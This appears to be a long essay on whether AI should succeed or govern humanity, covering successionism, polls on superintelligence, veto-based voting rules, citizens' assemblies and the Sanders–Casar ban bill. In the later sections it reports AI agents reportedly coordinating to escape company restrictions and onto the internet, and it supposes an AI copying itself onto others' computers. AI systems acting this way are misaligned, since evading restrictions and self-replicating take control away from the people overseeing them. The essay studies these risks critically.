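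Torres divides the programme into two steps: creating or becoming a new species, and then letting it replace humanity. Someone who accepts only the first step holds what Torres calls the coexistence view. Torres thinks coexistence is implausible because superior beings would have no use for ordinary people and would want the resources those people consumed. This prediction may be good, but it is weak evidence of what anyone wants. Torres's examples include Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, and Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic. Altman has talked about merging with machines and Amodei about uploaded minds, but in those remarks neither called for humanity to die out.

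One person can also say things that fit different views. Musk opposed Page in 2015 and founded a brain-implant company to help humans merge with AI. More recently, he called the spread of superintelligence to the stars "a great success condition for a biological bootloader", as quoted by Teslo. A bootloader is a small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main software.

### How many people believe it

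The computer scientist Jaron Lanier has said that people who would welcome replacement are few but hold influential positions. Teslo also thinks successionism is uncommon. Vox's reporter denies that it is a fringe view, noting that people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI came to the symposium. But at least one attendee, the former member of Congress Brad Carson, went to argue that AI should remain a tool. Faggella told him he was "in probably the only room in the country where most people disagree with you". If Faggella was right, the view is very rare outside that room.

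Handoverism seems to have more support, though nobody has measured it well. *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him* (Williams, 2026) cites Teslo's estimate that 30–40% of the AI safety community supports a handover, with a higher share inside the companies. Teslo had moved to San Francisco three weeks before she published her essay. Even if she had polled 40 people at random and 14 had said yes, the margin of error would put support anywhere from about 20% to 50%, and the people a newcomer meets are not a random sample. The AI safety community also has no clear boundary, so counting only full-time safety researchers could give a very different figure from counting everyone who reads the same blogs.

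Inconsistent definitions are a bigger problem than sample size. Williams defines handoverism as the belief that humanity *should* hand over control, while Parekh (2026), in *AI*, includes the belief that it *will*. Dean Ball, who heads OpenAI's work on "strategic futures", thinks most of the apparent agreement is about the prediction. He said in a lecture that it is consensus because people "share the intuition that it is inevitable", not because they think it is good (The Harvard Crimson, *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans*, 2026). A man who builds AI at a large company told Teslo that permanent rule by AI was "not my preferred outcome", but that he could see no other option once superintelligence existed. He is a handoverist under Parekh's definition but may not be under Williams's, and he might well vote against AI rule in a referendum.

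### The dispute of November and December 2026

Mills (2026) reported on 25 November, in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, that many people at Anthropic think superintelligent AI should take over some decisions from humans. Her evidence was mixed. She relied on unnamed sources for what Anthropic's staff believe, and wrote of a "consensus" among "some employees", which doesn't show how many hold the view. The executives she quoted against the idea work for competitors. But she also cited an old Anthropic slide describing a "utopia ruled by god in a box", and a February interview in which Amodei said of safety-critical cases that "we really want to turn it over" to AI.

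Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wrote that no gain in efficiency or security could justify giving up "legitimacy or self-determination" (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). He distinguished letting AI govern society from letting it complete a task such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He also accused rival executives of talking about human control without changing what they build. Axios, which published Mills's article, stands by it. Altman's public position is very close to Amodei's. Castro reports that Altman had called a gradual handover a "terrible idea", while Open Magazine's *Anthropic CEO Warns Against Human Surrender to AI, Backs Democratic Governance* attributes the phrase to Amodei.

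Williams does not believe Amodei's denial. He thinks support for a handover is a reasonable inference from Amodei's writing, and that other leaders at Anthropic have been much more explicit. In *Being Against Handoverism*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) compared the denial with Amodei's earlier public statements and found them consistent. Both can quote Amodei in support, since he wants AI to take over some life-critical decisions but has also said that people will often want to "stay in charge" even where AI would decide better.

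Mowshowitz is more worried that the companies have no worked-out alternative, which he calls "The Plan is No Plan". He thinks most of their leaders know that people do not want a handover. But every other scheme he has seen for living with superintelligence seems to him either worse or too unstable to last. One such scheme, from the OpenAI researcher Boaz Barak, would use AI monitoring to keep people in control and well-behaved systems ahead of dangerous ones. Mowshowitz replies that this would require a cap on the speed of progress, which Barak does not know how to set. The only alternative Mowshowitz considers no worse than a handover is not building superintelligence.

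If he is right, a company could bring about a handover that its chief executive sincerely opposes. A handover could also happen without anyone deciding on it. Suppose a government lets AI choose which taxpayers to audit, then set departmental budgets, then draft laws, each time because the AI makes fewer mistakes than officials do. After twenty such steps, the officials may no longer know how to run the country. The historian Yuval Noah Harari similarly fears that within five to twenty years people will no longer understand finance or politics.

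Amodei's distinction between governing and doing tasks is hard to apply here, because drafting a law is both. It may be more useful to ask whether people could take back the power they give an AI. A city can withdraw self-driving cars that start killing pedestrians, but it could not dismiss an AI that controlled the police and the electricity supply.

### Whether future minds belong in the electorate

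The best argument for successionism starts from Robert Goodin's principle that everyone whose interests a decision could affect should have a vote on it. If AI can be conscious, an enormous number of AI minds could one day exist, and their lives might be much better than human ones. Hendrycks (2026), in *Suicidal Compassion*, warns that utilitarians at AI companies imagine "a cosmos filled with blissful AIs" and might risk human extinction to achieve it. If there could be a trillion such AIs, the 8 billion people alive today would lose the vote by 125 to 1 even if they all voted No.

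Part of this argument is sound. If a mind can suffer, the fact that it runs on silicon is a poor reason to ignore it. A conscious AI that already existed would have interests, and a fair decision would have to consider them.

But the trillion minds will exist only if someone builds them, and if nobody does, no one has missed anything. A mind that may never exist has no settled interests to count, unlike someone who will be alive in 2200 and has an interest in what happens to today's nuclear waste. Adding possible beings to the electorate also fails to decide the question, because either option could produce beings who would favor it. If humanity survives, it might have a trillion descendants who would be glad that their ancestors refused to be replaced.

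Someone who ignores possible AIs because they may never exist cannot then count her possible great-grandchildren among the victims of extinction. She would also have to exclude most of the future generations Adrian Kent counted when he argued for very strict limits on the risks from particle colliders. The 8 billion people who are alive still seem reason enough to object.

Existing artificial minds would not fit easily into an electorate either. A company could train one to favour the company, then copy it a million times the night before an election. Equal votes are fair only if nobody can manufacture voters. Nick Bostrom and the researcher Carl Shulman, who take the moral claims of digital minds seriously, have discussed this problem. An AI without a vote could still have trustees to represent its interests, as Brighouse and Fleurbaey proposed for children. A successionist would be a bad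 trustee for AIs that do not exist yet, because he would be choosing which ones to create and then claiming to speak for them.

The AI that people actually build may also have no experiences. Skill at mathematics does not show that a system feels anything, and if an AI that feels nothing replaced us, nobody would be left to enjoy the future. It might also be conscious but value nothing worth having. A successionist can reply that even a small chance of a trillion good lives is worth a great deal, but the same arithmetic supports waiting. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom argued that a utilitarian should accept a delay of more than 10 million years to reduce existential risk by one percentage point. If a good future would last a billion years, a century's delay would lose one ten-millionth of it, so a century of research into consciousness would be worth the delay if it improved the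 odds of creating the right successor by more than one in ten million. A successionist who wants to hurry therefore needs another reason, such as a fear that the opportunity will pass.

Even if the successors were certain to be conscious and happy, that would not justify killing the people alive now. Parents may not kill their child to have two happier ones, because the child's right to live does not depend on being the best child they could have had. Page's charge of speciesism doesn't refute this, because someone can think that pigs and humans matter equally and still believe it is wrong to kill humans to make room for more pigs. A strict utilitarian may accept such killings in principle, but must then defend killing the child too.

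Most successionists would probably say that they do not want anyone killed. Torres's earlier book, *Human Extinction* (2023), helps to show what difference that makes. It separates the process of going extinct from the state of being extinct, and sorts opinions about extinction into three groups. On an equivalence view, extinction is bad only if the way it happens is bad, for example because people die in pain or against their will. On a further-loss view, being extinct is bad as well, because it cuts off everything valuable that would have come later. Pro-extinctionists think that being extinct would be better than continuing to exist. Applied to AI successors, the three groups judge as follows:

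| View | Someone kills everyone, and nothing follows | Someone kills everyone, and happy AIs follow | People freely stop having children, and happy AIs follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | Bad because of the killing | Just as bad | Not bad |
| Further loss | Bad, and worse because the future is lost | Bad, though the AIs may replace some of what is lost | Depends on whether AIs can replace what is lost |
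| Pro-extinction (successionist version) | Bad, because there is no successor | A good outcome, even if the killing was wrong | Good |

Someone who holds a further-loss view and also thinks an AI's happiness is as valuable as a person's is closer to successionism than she may realise. This may be why successionism turns up among people who worry a great deal about extinction. The killing remains an objection on every view in the table, unless a successionist thinks the result excuses it. Only the case in the last column avoids killing, and it requires everyone to choose childlessness for themselves, since neither a company nor a majority could make that choice for them.

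### Opinions, jobs and acts against everyone's will

Under the belief–action distinction, people may hold any of these views, publish them, organise symposiums about them and vote for candidates who share them. Because everyone has equal standing, a successionist gets one vote, with no extra votes for the machines he hopes will exist, and he would almost certainly be outvoted.

But companies do not currently need to win a vote. In most countries, a company may build the most powerful AI it can under fairly limited rules, which is close to letting any one person switch on the machine. Lovely (2026), in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, complains that nobody voted for the project of replacing people with machines. The lack of a vote is not enough to condemn a technology, since nobody voted for the telephone either. But the complaint is much stronger when the builders themselves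 think their product might kill people who never agreed to the risk.

Taking a job at such a company is harder to judge than holding an opinion. In late 2026, bloggers argued over a proposal called SURA ("stop unilaterally, raise awareness"). Under it, employees who think their company is recklessly building something that could end the world should quit and tell governments and the press why. Alexander opposes it. He supports a global pause, but failing that, he wants the more careful companies to stay ahead and use their lead to make AI safe before less careful rivals catch up. Vitalik Buterin (2026) replies in *Contra Scott on SURA* that this amounts to the same thing as an openly domineering race for power, because both plans have the supposed good guys building dangerous AI as fast as they can. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* that the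 burden of proof is on those who stay, and that they need a very good reason to keep building something that might kill everyone.

Alexander's reason could be sound for a company that really is more careful than the rest. But if five companies each believe they are the most careful, at least four are wrong, and all five have a reason to hurry. An employee cannot easily tell whether her company is the most careful one, and her salary gives her a motive to think well of it.

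This argument assumes that the employee wants humanity to survive. A successionist employee may not mind the outcome that her colleagues are trying to prevent. An airline would not employ a pilot who said he did not care whether the plane landed safely, and an AI company could reasonably keep a successionist away from the controls that shut down a dangerous system. But testing people's beliefs is unreliable because they can lie, and officials in Japan never agreed on how Hikari no Wa could prove that it had changed. Requiring several people to approve any dangerous step is a better safeguard because it also protects against careless or greedy employees. Outside safety-critical roles, successionists should keep their jobs, homes and votes, as even unreasonable citizens do on Jonathan Quong's account.

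Nobody has the right to replace or subdue everyone else against their will. Doing so would impose a risk of death or permanent subjection on 8 billion people, so Mill's harm principle clearly allows a government to prevent it, by force if necessary. Prevention should also be easier than it was with Aum's sarin, at least for now, because training the most powerful AI takes large data centres that are hard to hide. A few believers could not do this alone, but one working at an AI company might steal a model or secretly alter its goals.

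A handover that most people voted for would be a different problem. Mill thought a person could not validly sell himself into slavery, because he would be using his freedom to give up all later freedom. A vote to put AI in charge permanently would also take away the freedom of people who voted against it and of everyone born later. A majority may reasonably let AI run hospitals or set budgets, provided a later majority can take those powers back.

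## What the public says about superintelligence, and how its votes might be counted

No country has held a vote on whether to build superintelligence. The best evidence of how people would vote comes from American opinion polls, but Americans are only about 4% of the people a superintelligence could affect.

In 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, commissioned a poll of 2,000 adults, which the firm Bryson Gillette conducted between 29 September and 5 October. The poll described "superhuman AI" as systems that far exceed the best people at virtually all mental tasks, and added that supporters expected enormous benefits and critics extreme risks. Only 5% wanted companies to develop it as quickly as possible, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025).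 Another 64% thought that nobody should develop it until it was provably safe and controllable, or that nobody ever should. The full results, in Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), show that 30% said "never", so about 34% would accept superhuman AI once it was proven safe and controllable.

*The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports an online survey by the AI Policy Institute, which asked 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June 2026 to choose between pairs of policies. They preferred mandatory safety standards to no regulation by 78% to 8%, and a temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's to no regulation by 63% to 17%. But they preferred mandatory standards to an outright ban by 66% to 21%.

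In September 2026, Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, asked more than 1,300 likely voters about a proposal from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar to pause advanced AI and permanently ban superintelligence. The news site Common Dreams reports that 68% supported the proposal and 25% opposed it, with 63% of Republicans in support.

Blue Rose Research asked just over 2,000 adults about the futures that AI companies present as success. *Building an unpopular world* (Teslo, 2026), published on 28 November, gives the main results: 65% opposed a world without work, 59% rejected living in a world run by superintelligent AI, and 58% would press a button to stop AI from advancing.

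### Which side is the small minority

People who want to race ahead are a small minority in all of these polls. But people who want to forbid the technology can also be a minority, depending on which other options respondents are given.

| What people were choosing between | The losing view | Share who held it |
|---|---|---|
| How to develop superhuman AI | As quickly as possible | 5% |
| Mandatory standards or no regulation | No regulation | 8% |
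| A temporary ban or no regulation | No regulation | 17% |
| Mandatory standards or an outright ban | An outright ban | 21% |
| The Sanders–Casar proposal, yes or no | No | 25% |
| How to develop superhuman AI | Never | 30% |

The 5% figure rises to 16% if it also includes people who would let companies develop superhuman AI through normal business processes.

Support for a permanent ban is even harder to measure. In 2025, 30% said that nobody should ever develop superhuman AI. In the Blue Rose poll, 45% wanted no superintelligent AI agents to exist. The Sanders–Casar proposal, which includes a permanent ban, got 68%. Some of the increase may be real, since a year of alarming news separates the first poll from the others. But the Sanders–Casar question combined the ban with a temporary pause and safety rules, and it offered no milder alternative.

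The AI Policy Institute tested how support for banning a local data centre changed with the alternative offered. The ban was chosen by 57% of voters when the alternative was a data centre with no AI-specific rules, but by only 38% when the alternative was one with safety rules.

These answers can be consistent, because a person can prefer standards to a ban and a ban to no regulation. If the Data for Progress and AI Policy Institute samples both represent American voters, at least 68 + 66 − 100 = 34% of voters would support the Sanders–Casar proposal and also choose standards over a ban. The three options in the June poll form a clear order, with standards first, a ban second and no regulation last, so there is no cycle for an agenda-setter to exploit. But someone who could leave standards off the ballot could get a ban, much as Sweden's parliament shaped the 1980 result by deciding which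 three options voters saw.

Bryson Gillette tested respondents' knowledge of what current AI systems could do, and those who knew more were more cautious. Among the highest scorers, 72% thought that superhuman AI should wait for proof of safety or never be built, compared with 49% of the lowest scorers. Among people who work in AI, however, 52% supported unrestricted development. Heavily regulated development was the most popular approach in that group, so at least 52% must have supported it too, and some must have supported both. Respondents apparently reported approaches they could accept, including some they would not have chosen.

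A poll is also a poor substitute for a vote. Respondents hear a few sentences, answer in seconds and bear no responsibility for the result. Many people tend to agree with whatever a pollster reads out, which is a reason to discount the 82% who agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show they control it. The sponsors also have their own views on the issue. But the 5% is so low, and the later polls point so consistently in the same direction, that no plausible correction would turn the people who want to race into a majority.

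### Whether anyone authorised the risk

In a CBS interview broadcast in November 2025, Anderson Cooper asked Dario Amodei of Anthropic who had elected him and Sam Altman. Amodei replied, "No one. Honestly, no one" (quoted in Rogelberg 2025, *‘I’m deeply uncomfortable’*). He said he was uncomfortable with a few people making such decisions, and that this was one reason he had always wanted regulation.

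His critics think he has conceded their case. Lovely argues that a democratic process would begin by deciding whether to build the technology at all. Anthropic once asked about 1,000 Americans to help revise the principles that guide its AI model, Claude, but they could only suggest how Claude should behave and had no say in whether it should exist. Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* recalls that in 2016 Altman described a plan, never carried out, to let large parts of the world elect representatives to a governance board for OpenAI. The essay compares AI companies to a fertiliser maker in Toronto whose chief executive announces that a new compound might explode and kill everyone in North America, and argues that the authorities would not wait for him to finish his research.

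How well the comparison works depends on how likely people in the field think a catastrophe is:

- Evan Hubinger, who helps lead Anthropic's research on making AI safe, puts the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at above 10%, according to Common Dreams.
- Before a 2026 summit on existential risk, organisers surveyed the people attending. The 59 who agreed to publish their answers gave a median of 25% for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100.
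- Thousands of AI researchers answered a 2023 survey by the research group AI Impacts. The median chance of extinction or something similar was 5% on most versions of the question and 10% on one, as AI Impacts' *FAQ* explains.
- Truthdig attributes a figure of 20% to Elon Musk and 25% to Amodei. Amodei's own phrase was that things might go "really, really badly", which covers more than extinction.

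These figures measure different events over different periods, and none is based on a record of past cases. People who attend a summit on existential risk are likely to think the risk is high. The 2023 survey drew on a much broader group, but Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association for AI research, declined to take part because he thought many questions assumed a pessimist's point of view. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that he was one of about 20,000 researchers invited. If others declined for the same reason, the median is too high.

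The risk would be serious even if the estimate were far too high. A 5% chance of killing 8 billion people amounts to 400 million expected deaths. If that estimate were 10,000 times too high, the figure would still be 40,000, more than 300 times the 120 expected deaths that Adrian Kent objected to when he did the same calculation for the Brookhaven collider. The builders' own beliefs also matter. The physicists at CERN thought their critics were wrong about black holes, so as far as they could tell they were imposing no risk on anyone. But a developer who puts the chance of killing everyone at 10% believes he is risking other people's lives, and he owes them a justification even if the true risk turns out to be zero.

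### What the developers answer

Amodei mainly argues that governments should take more control. In September 2026 he called on the industry to slow down, saying that an extra year or two of safety research could "greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong", according to PBS News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time* (2026). Altman agreed within hours. He also told the United Nations Security Council that month that powerful AI should remain under human control and international oversight, as Castro reports.

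Amodei opposes giving the technology to a single government because he thinks a government could abuse it as easily as a company could. He told CBS that he would accept some kind of joint governance by several elected governments, but that this would be "the work of years". Lovely points out that Amodei also thinks extremely powerful AI could arrive as soon as 2027. If Amodei is right about both, the decisions that most need oversight may be made before it exists.

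Some people distrust calls for regulation. When Anthropic warned in 2025 about cyberattacks carried out with AI, Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, accused people who wanted "regulatory capture" of frightening legislators into restricting freely available models. Regulation can protect a large company from smaller rivals, which is a reason to examine a proposed rule carefully, but it does not show that the danger is invented.

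The developers have a stronger argument, which is that people would die during a delay whom superintelligence could have saved. Amodei thinks AI could help cure most cancers and double the human lifespan, according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*. Cancer kills about 10 million people a year. If superintelligence would end those deaths at once, a two-year delay would lead to 20 million deaths, or 0.25% of 8 billion people. On these numbers, the delay would save more lives than it lost if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than a quarter of a percentage point. Amodei's own view that a year or two could greatly reduce the risk therefore supports waiting, unless a less careful rival would use the time to get ahead.

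Companies could also argue that voters have elected legislatures with the power to stop them, and that those legislatures have mostly chosen not to. This is a fair reply to anyone who calls the companies lawless, but it is less convincing as evidence of consent. A legislature may fail to act because its members disagree about the remedy or because companies lobby them, and Congress cannot consent for the 96% of humanity outside the United States. Americans have not delegated the decision informally either. Common Dreams reports that in a Demand Progress poll of 2,257 likely voters, only 8% of Democrats, 9% of independents and 18% of Republicans trusted companies to give safety enough priority.

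Teslo complains instead that many people in the industry worry about extinction and assume that a future without it would be welcome. If most people dislike even the successful version, she argues, the companies are asking them to accept a 10% chance of death for something they do not want. The Blue Rose results support her on work and on rule by AI. They would be stronger evidence if respondents had also weighed the prospect of curing diseases, which 83% of people in the 2025 poll called a good reason to develop AI that matches human experts.

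### Counting what people can accept

People often find several policies acceptable, so a vote that records only their favourite loses useful information. In *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026) propose that each voter rank the options and mark the ones she accepts. The result is a list of the options that society consents to, which may include all, some or none of them. Someone else later chooses from the list.

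The simplest rule is an approval threshold, under which an option passes if a fixed share of voters approve it. Dong and colleagues prove that only rules of this kind meet four conditions. The rule must treat voters alike, treat two options alike if every voter values them equally, never reject an option because it gained an approval, and judge each option without regard to the others. The proof resembles Kenneth May's argument for majority rule, but it does not set the threshold, so it does not settle the disputes about supermajorities.

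A threshold also ignores how the opponents feel. It treats 40% of voters who mildly dislike an option for unrelated reasons exactly like 40% who agree that it would be the worst possible outcome. Dong and colleagues therefore adapt an idea that the economist Hervé Moulin published in 1981, which gives every group a veto in proportion to its size. A group can block an option if it meets two conditions:

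- Every member of the group disapproves of the option.
- The share of all options that every member prefers to it is greater than 1 − s, where s is the group's share of the voters.

Suppose there are four options: build superintelligence now, build it under licence, pause, or ban it for good. If a group ranks one of them last, its members prefer the other three, or 3/4 of the options, to it. They can block it if 3/4 is greater than 1 − s, where s is the group's share of the vote, so they need more than a quarter of the vote. A group with 30% can therefore block its worst option, but a group with 5% cannot. To block the option it ranks third, a group would need more than half of the vote.

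An invented electorate shows how this works:

| Group | Share | Ranking, best first | Accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racers | 5% | Now, licence, pause, ban | Now, licence |
| Builders | 30% | Licence, now, pause, ban | Licence, now |
| Cautious | 35% | Pause, licence, ban, now | Pause, licence, ban |
| Refusers | 30% | Ban, pause, licence, now | Ban, pause |

Building now is the refusers' last choice, so they can block it on their own. The builders can likewise block a permanent ban, even though 65% of voters accept one. No group is large enough to block licensing or a pause, so society consents to both. The veto protects both people who want the technology and people who fear it from their worst outcome.

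This rule has a weakness of its own, since it can let through options that hardly anyone accepts, as long as the opponents disagree about what is better. Dong and colleagues prefer a version that compares the size of the blocking group with the number of people who accept the option, instead of with the whole electorate. It guarantees that nothing passes without the approval of at least half the voters. It also makes blocking easier. With four options, a group that faces unanimous approval from everyone else can block its worst option if it has more than 20% of the vote. The three rules give different answers for the invented electorate:

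| Option | Voters who accept it | 50% threshold | Proportional veto | Approval-weighted veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build now | 35% | Fails | Blocked | Blocked |
| Build under licence | 70% | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Pause | 65% | Passes | Passes | Blocked |
| Ban for good | 65% | Passes | Blocked | Blocked |

The pause fails under the last rule because the racers and builders both prefer two of the four options to it. Together they are 35% of the voters, and 35/65 is about 0.54, just over the required one half. The builders alone would reach only 30/65, or about 0.46. So the 5% who want to race cannot block anything by themselves, but they decide whether society consents to a pause that 65% of voters accept.

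Dong and colleagues tried their rules on existing data, including 319 cases in which people ranked four AI-written answers to ethical questions. In 50 of these cases, a simple majority threshold accepted an answer that a group should have been able to block. The basic proportional veto accepted an answer with less than majority approval in 52. These failures suggest that the two rules protect against different problems, though choosing between chatbot answers is very different from choosing whether to risk extinction.

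The rules assume that people vote honestly, but in the invented electorate the refusers have a reason not to. Because they know the cautious voters will block building now anyway, they can falsely rank licensing last and veto it under the basic rule, which leaves a pause as the only option. The builders could try a similar trick against the pause, but they would have to rank it below a permanent ban and would then be too few to block the ban. If both groups did this, only a permanent ban would be left, the outcome the builders most wanted to avoid.

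A deeper problem for lethal technology is that a group's power depends on its size, not on what its members stand to lose. The 5% of voters who expect an option to kill them have the same veto as 5% who expect it to inconvenience them. Majority rule has the same defect, but people have reason to expect more from a rule presented as protecting minorities.

### The power to write the list

The number of options also affects which options a group can block. Suppose officials replace the single licensing option with 37 versions that differ in their fees and inspections, bringing the total to 40 options. A group that ranks a permanent ban last prefers 39 of the 40 options to it, or 97.5%, so it needs just over 2.5% of the vote to block the ban. Even if no one's views have changed, the racers, with their 5%, can now block a ban by themselves.

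Officials could also remove the minority veto by cutting the list to two options, to build or not to build, because a group would then need more than half of the vote to block either. Dong and colleagues note that with more options than voters, even one person may be able to block an option.

Replacing the list with a continuous scale does not remove this power. Suppose people vote on a cap for the computing power a company may use to train an AI, anywhere between 1 and 10,000 units. A group with 5% of the vote that wants the highest cap can rule out roughly the lowest 5% of the range. On a linear scale, that means caps from 1 to about 500. But engineers often measure computing power in factors of ten, and on that scale the lowest 5% runs only from 1 to about 1.6. So whether the group can prevent a strict cap or hardly affect it depends on a choice of scale that seems merely technical.

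A fair process would therefore need people with no stake in the result to write the options, and probably a rule that merges near-duplicates. Those people would still have to judge which differences matter, since someone who thinks every licence is reckless would treat 37 licensing options as one, while a company's lawyers would count each separately.

### A citizens' assembly on the pace of AI

Ordinary people could control the list instead of officials and companies. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), Hélène Landemore and Taiwan's cyber ambassador, Audrey Tang, propose a global citizens' assembly to help set how fast companies develop the most powerful AI. The assembly would reflect humanity's diversity and be independent of AI companies and national governments.

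Landemore and Tang start from the fact that the race continues even though the heads of the leading companies have said they want to slow down, and more than 1,300 employees have asked Washington to support an international slowdown. Each company fears its rivals, and the United States and China fear each other. Landemore and Tang compare this to Rousseau's story of a stag hunt. Several hunters can catch a stag if they all stay at their posts, but if one leaves to catch a hare, the stag escapes and the others go hungry. Nobody prefers a hare to a share of the stag, so a hunter leaves only if he expects someone else to leave first. The remedy is to assure each side that the others are holding back, which requires a way to check and a witness whom all sides believe.

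Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to give outside evaluators the same access as an employee. Landemore and Tang reply that a rival has little reason to trust evaluators when the company engages them and sets the risk limits they apply. An assembly independent of all companies and governments might be more credible.

Whether the race is a stag hunt depends on how likely and how bad its leaders think disaster would be. Suppose that slowing down together is worth 4 to each country, and that racing ahead while the other waits is worth 6, or 0 if it ends in disaster. A president who puts the chance of disaster at 40% values racing at 3.6 and would rather slow down, if she trusts her rival to do the same. A president who puts it at 10% values racing at 5.4 and would race even if she trusted her rival completely. If she valued disaster at −20 instead of 0, racing would be worth only 3.4 to her,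 and she might hold back. Reassurance from an assembly can help leaders who already fear disaster, but the others would first need a persuasive account of the danger or a penalty for racing.

The assembly would also struggle to represent the world while satisfying China and the United States, the two countries that matter most. A worldwide lottery for 1,000 seats would select about 170 Chinese members and about 40 Americans. The US government might not let such a body set the pace of its industry, and other governments might doubt that members from China could speak freely. A lottery can also miss small minorities. If 1% of people hold a view, an assembly of 100 has about a 37% chance (0.99^100) of including none of them. People who warn of a danger that nearly everyone finds absurd could not count on having a member, so they would need a right to testify, as the critics of recombinant DNA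 did in Cambridge.

When Bryson Gillette asked Americans who should determine whether and how to develop advanced AI, they put international scientific organisations first, with national regulators close behind. Respondents who scored lowest on AI knowledge put technology companies first.

### What an assembly could decide

The preference for scientists is reasonable for some questions. If an AI model starts copying itself onto other companies' computers, somebody has to find out within hours what it is doing. An assembly that meets at weekends is too slow for that, and sharing the details might help others cause the same accident. But how large a risk of extinction to accept for a cure for cancer is a moral question, the kind Robert Dahl would not leave to specialists. Ordinary citizens can decide it after hearing the evidence, and it does no harm if they take months.

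In an emergency, officials may have to shut down a data centre before they can consult the public, but an assembly could decide beforehand when they may do so, for how long, and who must approve an extension. Afterwards, another assembly could examine whether the officials stayed within those limits. The same review would cover companies.

France has tried a version of this for climate policy. In 2019 and 2020, a convention of 150 citizens chosen by lot worked out a socially fair way to cut emissions by at least 40% from their 1990 level. The target was already fixed, and the members decided who should bear which burdens. President Emmanuel Macron had promised to pass their proposals on "without filter", but his government dropped or weakened many of them. The convention shows that randomly chosen people can produce detailed policy on a technical subject, but that they have little control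 over what happens to it if the government is free to ignore them.

Dividing the work this way is harder for superintelligence than for emissions, which scientists can measure. Suppose an assembly decides that no company may take more than a one in a million chance of causing extinction, and leaves experts to judge whether a project stays below the limit. Hubinger's figure for the coming decade is more than 100,000 times higher, while other experts think the danger is close to zero. Whether the project was allowed would then depend more on which experts judged it than on the number the citizens had agreed on.

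## A proposed law against building superintelligence

On 3 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced a bill that would forbid superintelligence altogether. No expert would have to decide whether a project's risk of extinction was low enough, though somebody would still have to decide what counts as superintelligence. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* calls Sanders the first prominent American politician to want an outright ban. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would do the following:

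- Nobody could develop or deploy superintelligence, and a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would supervise the destruction of any that existed.
- Work on advanced AI would stop at once, until the department was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reports that "advanced" means trained with 10²⁵ or more operations.
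- After the pause, companies would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI, and its approval before each public release.
- People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years. Companies would face a "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk explains as forced dissolution and a permanent end to their business.
- The United States would seek agreements to ban superintelligence everywhere, and use export controls to hinder it abroad.

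Ten thousand of Nvidia's H100 chips, the industry standard in 2023 and 2024, would perform 10²⁵ operations in about a month at 40% of their top speed. The pause therefore applies to large companies and nearly no one else. It has no end date. An official who disliked AI could prolong it by leaving posts empty, and one who wanted faster AI development could shorten it by filling them quickly and writing lenient rules.

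Reports differ on whether Sanders and Casar have formally introduced the bill. MeriTalk wrote that Sanders introduced it on 3 September, but that day's press release, Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, called it "forthcoming", and Axios noted that the full text was not yet out. The text appeared on 23 September. Stan reports that the two introduced the bill that day, but Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) called it "as-yet unnumbered" that afternoon. A bill gets a number when a member files it. Sanders's proposed moratorium on AI data centres, for example, became S. 4214 in the U.S. Senate in March. So Sanders and Casar only announced the superintelligence bill on 3 September, and any formal introduction probably came no earlier than 23 September.

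The sponsors argue that companies have already lost control of their systems. Their main example is from July, when more than 1,000 AI agents at OpenAI got onto the internet and coordinated to break the company's restrictions. They also say the bill would hold companies to their word, since OpenAI once said it would "halt further development" if it could not operate its technology safely, and Anthropic and Meta made similar promises. These promises support the pause better than the ban, because the companies promised to stop only until they had safeguards.

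### Crimes without a victim

The law often punishes dangerous conduct before anyone is hurt. The Model Penal Code, a template that many American states have drawn on, makes it a crime to recklessly put another person in danger of death or serious injury. Someone who fires a rifle through an occupied house is guilty even if he misses everyone. A person acts recklessly if he knowingly ignores a substantial and unjustifiable risk, and doing so is a gross departure from how a law-abiding person would behave.

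This definition does not fit AI developers well. An engineer who puts the chance of killing everyone at 10% knows of a substantial risk, but a colleague building the same machine who puts it at zero does not, and so is not reckless. A company that feared prosecution would then have a reason to hire people who see no risk. Jurors would also have to decide whether possible cures justified the risk, which is the question that divides the public.

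Attempt is a separate crime. Under the Code, a person attempts a crime if he means to commit it and takes a substantial step towards it. Once building superintelligence was illegal, someone who assembled chips and began a training run for that purpose could be guilty of attempt even if the run failed. Someone who meant to build a weaker, legal system and accidentally built superintelligence would not be guilty of attempt.

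Legislators can avoid questions about a person's state of mind by forbidding a measurable act. A driver with 0.08% alcohol in his blood breaks the law in nearly every American state, even if he feels sober. Similarly, the Model Penal Code presumes recklessness when someone knowingly points a firearm at another person, whether or not he thought it was loaded.

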